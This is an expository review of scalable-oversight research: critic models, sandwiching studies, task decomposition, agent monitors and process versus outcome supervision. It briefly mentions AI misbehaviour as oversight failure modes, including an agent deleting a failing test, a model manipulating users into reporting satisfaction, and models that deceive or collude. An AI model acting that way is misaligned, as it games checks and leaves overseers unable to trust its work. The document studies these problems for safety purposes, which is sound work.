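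CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues described the rate as "still quite high". Reviewers using CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. But critic models that caught more real bugs also tended to report more nonexistent ones. The researchers could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

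CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When it raised a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of the "flawless" answers.

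These percentages overstate how much the critiques helped, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. The reviewers had also just read an argument against the answer, which may have wrongly persuaded some of them. Neither OpenAI experiment trained a new model on the assisted judgments to see whether it would be better.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard for the rater to assess, another critic could critique it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether each further critique makes the rater's job easier.

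In the first experiment, 32 university graduates worked on multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. Some answered a question directly. Others saw two of those answers, wrote a critique and chose their own answer. At the next level, participants saw the two answers and two critiques of them before choosing. On the math questions, accuracy rose from 66 percent for direct answers to 83 percent for critiques, 91 percent for critiques of critiques and 94 percent after one further level.

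Each level also used more people's work, which could improve accuracy by itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort:

| Task | Vote among direct answers (%) | Vote among critiques (%) | Critique of critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Math | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
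| Figure reasoning | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Critiquing usually worked better than answering directly, but critiquing the critiques did at most four percentage points better than taking a vote among ordinary critiques. Each task had 64 questions, so four points amounts to fewer than three questions.

Wen and colleagues then gave participants answers and critiques written by AI models, on tasks where the models outperformed them. On hard math questions, the participants scored 44 percent alone and 69 percent after seeing two answers from a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 63 percent itself. Adding the model's critiques raised their score to 70 percent, but adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 66 percent. Critiques of critiques also lowered accuracy when a smaller model supplied the material, both on the math questions and on an English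 test.

The differences were small, but they do not support the idea that judging keeps getting easier with each level. Wen and colleagues also found that models struggled notably with higher-level critiques, and models would have to write most of those critiques in longer chains.

### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

To test whether assistance works, researchers need tasks that the raters cannot do reliably but someone else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind, called sandwiching because the model's abilities lie between those of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then check the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would then assess it. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone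 would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that here the experts can catch their mistakes.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants chatted with a model while answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers specialized school and professional subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories. They had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole story.

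| | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with the best prompting method tested | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model clearly outperformed both the model alone and people alone. But Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts, and they told participants the correct answer after each question, which real raters would not learn. The results for each test also came from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth who scored too well alone to count as a non-expert.

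Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy on MMLU. When the combined vote of the four participants reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent, the answer was correct only 81 percent of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they had little knowledge to check them against.

### Were participants judging the model or deferring to it?

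Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these results in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If close questioning of the model were the main reason participants succeeded, one might expect the opposite pattern.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the MMLU score. Suppose participants knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed the others from four options. They would score about 57 percent alone, which is what they scored. If they accepted the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57 percent of those questions, their score would rise to about 76 percent.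 The actual score was 75.4 percent.

This explanation isn't certain, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also fits the QuALITY results less well. The same calculation predicts 72 percent there, but participants scored 76.8, and the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. Participants on that test could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, so they could check what it told them.

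Using a model's answers to fill gaps in one's knowledge is useful, but it isn't oversight. It works only while people have knowledge that the model lacks, and they will have less such knowledge as models improve.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions whose answers their participants were unlikely to know. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had put the questions to it directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

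Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by always choosing the model's original answer. Across all participants, the model's original answer was wrong 192 times, and participants corrected it in 72 of those cases. But they also failed to choose the original answer about 100 times when it was right.

Only some of the 72 successes came from skilled investigation by the participant. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, after giving the wrong one earlier. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

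Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy when the model's original answer was wrong, without a matching loss when it was right. These participants also moved less toward the model's answer. On average, their odds in favor of it tripled, while the others' rose fivefold.

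### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

People might do better if they could check the model's claims online. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then had about 20 minutes per question for online research. GPT-4's answers were correct 75 percent of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

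The guided group scored 73 percent and the other group 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert, which may partly explain the result.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and participants may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one of them. In the trial example, a rater who confirms the number of patients, the dose and the length of the study may come to trust the false claim about hospital admissions.

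Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest.

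### Combining human and AI raters

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people and AI raters have different strengths, so a combination could be more accurate than either alone. They describe two such combinations. In rater assistance, an AI helps a person by criticizing the output or doing part of the rating. In hybridization, people and AI raters judge separately, and a rule determines whose judgment to use for each item, for example by comparing the raters' confidence.

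Bridgers and colleagues want to keep people involved partly because people are the source of information about human values, and partly because AI systems might learn to deceive or collude. A reader of their post replied that a model that could predict a human committee's decision would make the committee unnecessary. Bridgers answered that somebody would still have to check whether those predictions were accurate.

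Assistance can fail through over-reliance, when a rater accepts bad advice, or under-reliance, when a rater rejects good advice. Study 1 had plenty of both. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a rater corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers but abandons a share $l$ of its right ones. Compared with copying the model, the rater's accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,l$$

In Study 1, the model was right 75 percent of the time. Raters corrected about 38 percent of its errors but abandoned about 18 percent of its correct answers, which left them four percentage points less accurate than if they had copied it. If the model were right 95 percent of the time and raters corrected the same share of its errors, they would have to abandon fewer than 2 percent of its correct answers to do better than copying it. Under-reliance therefore lowers accuracy more as models improve.

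But as with open consultancy, a rater who believes everything the model says can look accurate without overseeing the model. Developers therefore need to know how many errors their raters catch and how many correct answers they reject, as well as their overall accuracy.

Hybridization avoids deference because the human raters never see the AI's judgment. But it requires a good way to decide whether to trust the human or the AI on each item. Suppose an AI rater is right 90 percent of the time on half the items and 60 percent on the rest, while people are right 70 percent of the time on all of them. Sending each item to the better rater gives 80 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the AI alone. Sending each to the worse one gives 65 percent. Confidence could guide this choice, since Carro and colleagues' more confident participants were right more often, but Bowman and colleagues'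 results show it can also mislead.

*Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments on other kinds of human–AI teams by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). On average, the teams performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, though the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. Teams tended to beat both when the person was the stronger partner, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, which is the case scalable oversight is mainly meant for.

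### When does an assistant add expertise?

An assistant extends what raters can judge when it gives them something they can check independently. The people who planted flaws in summaries could recognize a correct critique because they already knew the flaw. Participants answering questions about stories could look up a quotation. But when participants in Study 1 had only the model's claim about a point of contract law, they had to look for contradictions or decide how much to trust the model.

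Access to outside sources isn't enough if the rater doesn't know what to look for. Participants in Study 2 could search the whole internet, but their research often left them more confident in a wrong answer. An assistant could help by naming the one claim the answer depends on and saying what evidence would disprove it. GPT-4's research questions were meant to do this, but experts considered most of them unhelpful. A rater might also do better by forming a view before seeing the model's answer, although the ten unaided researchers in Study 2 are too small a group to show this.

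In the trial example, an assistant could tell the rater that subgroups chosen after the fact are weak evidence, but the rater could only believe it or not. The assistant could instead suggest dividing the patients into twenty groups at random and looking at the results for each. If one of these meaningless groups shows a benefit as large as the one in the summary, a rater with no statistical training can see that the reported benefit could be due to chance. But someone other than the assistant would have to choose the groups and do the calculation, or the rater would still have to trust the assistant.

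## Can splitting a task let a rater judge outputs too long to read?

A biostatistician could judge the clinical-trial summary without an assistant if she had time to read all 300 pages. Task decomposition is meant for this situation, where the main obstacle is the amount of material. Someone splits the job into questions that each take a few pages to answer, and a person then combines the answers. For the misleading summary, the tree of questions might look like this:

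- Is the summary accurate?
  - Did the drug cut hospital admissions by a fifth?
    - Which patients does this figure cover?
    - Did the investigators choose that group before they saw the data?
  - Did patients tolerate the drug well?
    - How many patients left the trial, and why?
    - How many had serious side effects, with the drug and without it?
  - Does the summary leave out an important result?
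    - What did the investigators plan to measure?
    - What did they find for each of those measures?

Whoever answers the top question reads three short answers instead of the report. Some of the lowest-level questions still require searching the whole report, since a patient's withdrawal could appear on any page. These questions are split again by page range, so thirty helpers might search ten pages each while another adds up what they find. One of the thirty will read the table on page 212 and report the liver damage.

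### Iterated amplification

Paying thirty people to check every summary would be far too expensive. In iterated amplification, copies of the model being trained do the helpers' work. Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$ and the model $X$, and write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the model. Training repeats three steps:

1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion, which a copy of $X$ answers. The person can use that answer in choosing the next subquestion.
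2. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question.
3. $X$ learns to give the same answer directly, and the person starts again with the improved copies.

At first $X$ answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help, such as how many withdrawals a single page lists. Once $X$ can answer these, the person can use it to count withdrawals over ten pages, and $X$ learns to do this too. The person can then use the ten-page answers to cover a hundred pages. If every question has three subquestions, a tree ten levels deep has $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, questions at the bottom, but the person never combines more than three answers at a time.

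To reduce the work further, a second model learns to predict how the person would choose subquestions and combine the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this form of the method imitative amplification, because $X$ imitates what the person and the copies produce together. Christiano and colleagues expected many real applications to train a reward model on the team's judgments instead, so the team would replace the single rater in RLHF.

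They tested the method on five computational puzzles. In one, $X$ was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to give an item's position after many repetitions. The problem of finding its position after 32 repetitions was split into two questions: where it would be after 16, and where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more.

The model $X$ learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions per puzzle, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program wrote the subquestions instead of a person, so the experiment supports the training procedure but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, does not show that people can usefully split real questions.

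### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI ran the main early test with human raters. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A simple program split the text into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries until only one remained. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

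| Level | What the model summarized | Maximum summary length | Tasks in an average book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| Second | 10 to 13 summaries from the bottom level | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Higher levels | Usually 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | A few, ending in one |

The model also saw its summaries of earlier parts of the book, so that it had some idea of the story so far.

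Raters wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries from the model. At the bottom level they read the passage itself. At higher levels they read only the summaries from the level below, and Wu and colleagues told them to judge the new summary against those, not the book. Reading a bottom-level passage took about two and a half minutes, and each comparison took another minute and a half. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took more than another hour. Judging a complete book therefore took over 50 times as long as one judgment in the tree.

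For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two raters read each book in full, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the model's summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. Of the best model's summaries, over 5 percent received a 6 and over 15 percent received a 5. The raters' summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's.

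Raters also scored the full-book summaries significantly lower than the results of any single step in the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this because the final summary contains the errors from every level below it. Raters who oversee a task this way can therefore approve each step and still end up with a poor result.

Further training at the higher levels didn't solve the problem. Models trained only on the opening passages and one second-level summary did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline. They found that raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so bad work at one level made judgments at the next level less reliable.

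### What the book summaries lost between levels

Some errors began in the lowest-level summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A rater who read the same passage might well have accepted this. Raters at the next level would have read "marriage" in their source material, so a summary that repeated it would have looked accurate to them.

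The model lost other information as it summarized its own summaries. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds gradually through details too minor to include in a chapter summary. The model also confused characters, and its summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention his presidency.

Raters might have caught some of these mistakes if they could have consulted the original text when the summaries looked confusing or contradictory. Wu and colleagues liked this idea but did not try it, partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole book at once, but raters still don't have 12 hours to read one. A tree of summaries also remains useful for tracing a suspicious statement back to the passage it came from.

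### Judging arguments one step at a time

Factored cognition is the broader idea that many people or models could solve a problem together, each seeing only a small piece of it. The research organization Ought (2020) tested it with people judging arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them.

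Each judge saw one step of the argument. Some decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims would establish the main claim if they were all true. A claim passed only if every step passed.

Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full argument, step-by-step judging classified 69 percent of the 49 claims correctly. It passed only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the pass mark for this result after seeing the data, and three other pass marks gave 55, 59 and 67 percent. The choice mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

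Three years later, in *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought had models answer the subquestions. They worked mainly with papers on clinical trials. One task was to find how well the patients in each group had kept to their treatment, which is close to how many left the trial and why. The existing system picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and answered from it. Most of its errors were false claims that the paper didn't give this information, and it made all of these because it had picked the wrong paragraph.

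A developer inspected the intermediate results to find the step that had failed, then changed that step. The new version checked every paragraph for relevance, based its answer on several of them, and was given examples of good answers. Accuracy rose from 53 to 70 percent. On a second task, describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, another decomposition raised accuracy from 25 to 65 percent, though the test covered only 20 trials.

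Decomposition isn't always worth the effort. On the simpler question of whether a trial used a placebo at all, it scored 98 percent, while a plain keyword search scored 94. These results show that splitting can help a model read a long document when the developer has the correct answers to compare against. A rater would have to notice the failing step without them.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job has 50 parts, all of which must be right, and each part has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that the whole job is right is

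$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

or 36 percent. With 200 parts, the number of bottom-level passages in an average book, it falls to about 2 percent. To get all 50 parts right 90 percent of the time, the error rate for each part would have to be about 0.2 percent.

Some tasks tolerate more errors than this. A mistake about a minor scene need not spoil a book summary, because the next level of summary leaves out most of the detail. Checking for flaws tolerates far fewer errors. If a rater rejects a report whenever any of 50 checks finds a flaw, and each check independently has a 2 percent chance of finding one that isn't there, the rater will reject 64 percent of sound reports.

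The rater could accept any report with no more than one alarm, which would cut wrongful rejections to 26 percent. But a report with one serious flaw would then pass about 38 percent of the time, even if the check on the flawed part caught the flaw 98 percent of the time.

Ought's results look much like this. Its arguments averaged about four steps. If judges independently and wrongly rejected about a fifth of the steps in true arguments, about 40 percent of the true claims would pass, close to the 10 out of 24 that did. Some of those arguments were badly constructed, so judges' mistakes were not the only cause of the rejections.

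Even if a rater has correct answers to every part of a task, they can still combine them into a wrong overall answer. Reppert and colleagues cite an experiment by Press and colleagues (2022) in which models got the overall question wrong about 40 percent of the time when they had answered all of its subquestions correctly. Those models are old, so the figure is probably out of date, but a person combining answers on an unfamiliar subject can make the same kind of mistake.

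The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If one model answers all 50 questions, its mistakes will tend to occur together. With the same 2 percent average error rate, more jobs would then be entirely right, but the bad ones would contain many errors.

Shared errors do more damage when the parts are separate pieces of evidence for one conclusion, a problem Bowkis and colleagues raise about safety assessments of AI systems. Suppose five analyses all find a drug safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If all five rest on the same faulty assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. A person who reads only the five conclusions can't tell whether they share an assumption. Repeating each check reduces random error but wouldn't correct a shared assumption.

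### Which tasks resist splitting?

Some judgments depend on how distant parts of a document fit together. Suppose page 20 of the trial report says the investigators planned to follow patients for twelve months, and page 180 gives results after six. Both pages are accurate. Someone has to compare them to notice the problem, and a helper who reads only ten pages sees at most one of them.

Checking every combination of sections takes more work as the combinations get larger. Thirty ten-page sections make 435 pairs, which a model could check quickly, but they make 4,060 groups of three, and the number keeps growing for relations that involve more sections. Mystery novels pose the same difficulty, as Wu and colleagues point out, because a detail in an early chapter may turn out to matter only at the end. Large code changes can pose it too, when two individually correct edits conflict.

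Evidence can also be spread so thinly that no short extract contains it. One of Ought's false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Other details in the review made this clear, but the opposing expert could not fit them into a short quotation. A flaw in a long argument can be spread through the tree in a similar way.

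Other tasks are hard to split because choosing the questions requires expertise that the rater lacks. One question in the tree for the trial summary is whether the investigators chose the subgroup before they saw the data. A biostatistician would ask this immediately, but a rater with no statistical training would probably leave it out. The summary could then be misleading even if every remaining question had a correct answer.

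Judges in Ought's experiment had trouble noticing what was missing even when they had only one step to consider. At one pass mark, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model could eventually propose the subquestions itself. The rater would then have to trust the model to include the important ones. A model can be poor at this. In Recchia's second study, the research questions GPT-4 proposed were mostly unhelpful, although much better models now exist.

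It is still reasonable to try splitting difficult tasks. Christiano and colleagues require only that a person with several copies of the model does somewhat better than one copy alone, since training can build on even a small improvement. Their proposal allows the process to be slow and wasteful, and the copies can work one after another when parts of the task depend on each other. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, and copies trained only to answer the question should not have those problems.

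This argument works best when the person's contribution is an improvement. If the person omits the subgroup question every time, the model learns to omit it too. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that determining which tasks can be split was an open problem, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still describes it as one.

### Long reports and agent transcripts

The outputs that most need splitting are now often records of work by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions. An agent might modify a large program or try to replicate a scientific paper. *What Did the Agent Actually Do* (2026) notes that an agent can do more in such a run than a user can follow. It proposes a monitor that picks out decisions that affect the user's goals, the limits the user set, or the meaning of the results, and links each decision to evidence from the run.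 Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers these kinds of decisions in software engineering.

For a coding agent, one such decision might be to delete a failing test. A user would want to know about that, but would not want to read the record of every file the agent opened. Showing the rater only selected decisions differs from the book experiment, where the tree covered all of the text. It saves more of the rater's time, but no human reviews a decision that the monitor misses.

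*LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long business tasks, divides the judging among three judges. One scores how the agent planned and recovered from problems, another how well it carried out the required procedures, and a third the finished product. They see a condensed sequence of the important actions instead of the full transcript. Agents must also save intermediate products that can be checked separately. For written material, experts work chapter by chapter and attach the exact source lines that support each chapter, so anyone checking it later can start from those lines.

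*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* discusses a related approach in which people receive only the hard pieces of a task. It cites two 2026 studies, one on fact-checking and one covering nine tasks, which found that the main limits were how the work was divided between people and AI and how the assistance was designed, and that people's raw accuracy mattered less. This is encouraging for decomposition, because developers can change how they divide the work more easily than they can find better raters.

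Developers may also try giving the whole output to a model judge instead of a human rater. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) introduces LongJudgeBench to test whether such judges are reliable on long outputs. Because the benchmark doesn't test human raters, a good score would support replacing them on those tasks but wouldn't show that splitting a task helps them.

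To measure that benefit, researchers would need to give two groups of raters the same long output and the same amount of time, split the task for only one group, and compare both groups' judgments with a known answer. Neither of the early experiments with human raters did this. Wu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on judgments of whole books and thought doing so would be infeasible with simple methods. Ought compared its step-by-step judges with people who saw only the claim, even though the reviews were short enough for them to read in full.

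## Does checking each reasoning step catch what checking the answer misses?

Task decomposition needs someone to choose the parts, but a model that writes out its reasoning has already divided the work into steps that a rater can check. Process supervision rewards the model for each sound step. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only the final answer.

Outcome supervision is cheap when the answers are known in advance, as in most school mathematics, because a program can compare the model's answer with the right one. But it also rewards right answers that come from bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, published several examples from their own models. In one, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The question is how far he fell short. He sold 65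 crates, so the answer is 55. Split into single steps, the model's solution ran:

1. Sam's sales come to 55 crates.
2. 120 − 55 = 65.
3. So Sam sold only 65 crates.
4. 120 − 65 = 55, so he fell 55 crates short.

Step 1 contains an addition error, and step 3 treats the shortfall as the sales. The two errors cancel, so a program that checks only the answer gives this solution full marks. If the model had added correctly but still made the mistake in step 3, it would have answered 65 and received no marks, so outcome supervision would have punished it for fixing one of its errors. A rater checking the steps would have stopped at the addition error in step 1.

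### From step labels to a score

Uesato and colleagues showed raters the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing that step. Every step before the marked one got the label "correct", and the marked step and all later ones got "incorrect". Raters therefore didn't need to judge the later steps separately. The meaning of a separate label can be unclear when a calculation is valid in itself but uses a wrong number from an earlier step.

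Developers use the labels to train a step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model. After each step $t$, the model takes the problem and the solution so far and outputs a probability $p_t$ that the step is correct. Developers can use it to choose the best of many solutions or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

To compare whole solutions, they need a single score for each. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step scores:

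$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and read the product as the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly favors short solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 give 0.54, while five steps, four at 0.97 and one at 0.6, give 0.53. The products are almost equal, although only the short solution contains a doubtful step. Taking the lowest step score instead gives 0.97 and 0.6. The choice of rule made little difference when they used the scores to choose among solutions. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum.

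### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision for language models. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Raters labeled 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers counted wrong final answers, as well as solutions that reached the right answer with at least one wrong step.

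| Training of the model | What chose among its solutions | Wrong answer (%) | Wrong step behind a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitated human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Accuracy was about the same in all three cases, but the model rewarded only for answers reached correct answers through bad reasoning far more often. Most of the improvement came from imitating full human solutions, which is itself a form of process supervision, and the process reward model added little.

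One reason is that the outcome reward model had, in effect, learned to check steps. Its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, but its predictions matched the raters' step labels 85 percent of the time and its own training labels 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the outcome, as when a model manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

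The figures for wrong steps are also imprecise. The 3.5 percent is an average over raters, and it would be 0.5 percent if both raters had to find an error and 6.5 percent if one was enough. Raters agreed less about solutions with right answers than about the training solutions, many of which had wrong answers, because a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake. Process supervision is supposed to catch bad steps behind right answers, but those were the hardest cases for raters to judge.

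Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had the process reward model pick one solution per problem. It picked a correct solution 78.2 percent of the time, clearly more often than an outcome reward model or a majority vote did. On recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the process reward model scored 72.9 percent, the outcome reward model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3.

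The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a controlled test with smaller ones. They used the large process reward model in place of human raters and trained each small model on the same solutions with a different kind of label. The small models trained on step labels performed best at every quantity of data.

### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

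Uesato and colleagues concluded that process supervision, which checks each reasoning step, and outcome supervision, which checks only the final answer, lead to similarly accurate final answers. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision leads to more accurate ones, and they attributed the difference in results mainly to scale. They had about 80 times as many step labels. In their controlled test, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made.

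The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. When most attempts fail, the label "wrong" gives the reward model little information, while step labels show which of the many steps caused the failure.

The teams also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so their result shows that step labels help find right answers, but not how often the process reward model catches a bad step in a solution with a right answer. Their raters rarely saw such solutions, because the researchers selected convincing solutions with wrong answers, which were the most useful for training the reward model. Uesato and colleagues provide more direct evidence about bad reasoning that leads to right answers, but only for grade-school problems.

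### How often is the answer right and a step wrong?

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this on harder problems. They collected solutions from twelve openly available models, and people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5 percent contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench's olympiad problems and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set.

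On the hardest problems, then, checking the answer missed bad reasoning about half the time. The models tested are now old, and stronger ones may make fewer such errors on the same problems. But the rate rose with difficulty for all of them, so newer models may show the same pattern on problems that are hard for them.

*ProcessBench* also tests reward models, which have to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. It covers only mathematics. Later benchmarks extend the idea to logic and science (*LSR-Ben*, 2026) and to recent open-ended problems at the limit of what models can solve (*Hard2Verify*, 2025). *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human annotation. Many openly available checkers did worse on it than larger proprietary models.

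### Can models supply the step labels?

The most common way to get step labels without paying people is Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and a program counts how many continuations reach the known answer. In one version, the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches it. In another, the step's score is the fraction that do. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a variant that uses less computation because it finds the first wrong step by repeatedly halving the section to search.

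Monte Carlo estimation measures whether a solution can still reach the right answer after a step, not whether the step is correct. In the bread example, the model wrote a wrong total but still reached the right answer, so this method could label the total as correct. A weak model can also fail to reach the right answer from a correct step, making that step look wrong.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels from people, from a model judge that read each step, and from Monte Carlo estimation. They tested the reward models on ProcessBench, using a score (F1) that is high only if a model both finds the errors in flawed solutions and accepts the sound ones. They also had each reward model choose the best of eight solutions, and graded its choice by the final answer.

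| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding wrong steps (F1) | Right answer chosen from eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels worked best for finding wrong steps, with less than a third of the data. They worked worst for choosing right answers, but the differences were small, and a majority vote beat all three methods at 66.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A reward model that accepts these solutions gets credit when the test checks only the answer. They also found that many existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final step, which suggests that the models had drifted towards judging the answer.

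On Omni-MATH, even the model trained on human labels found the first wrong step in only 30 percent of flawed solutions, while it accepted 86 percent of the sound ones.

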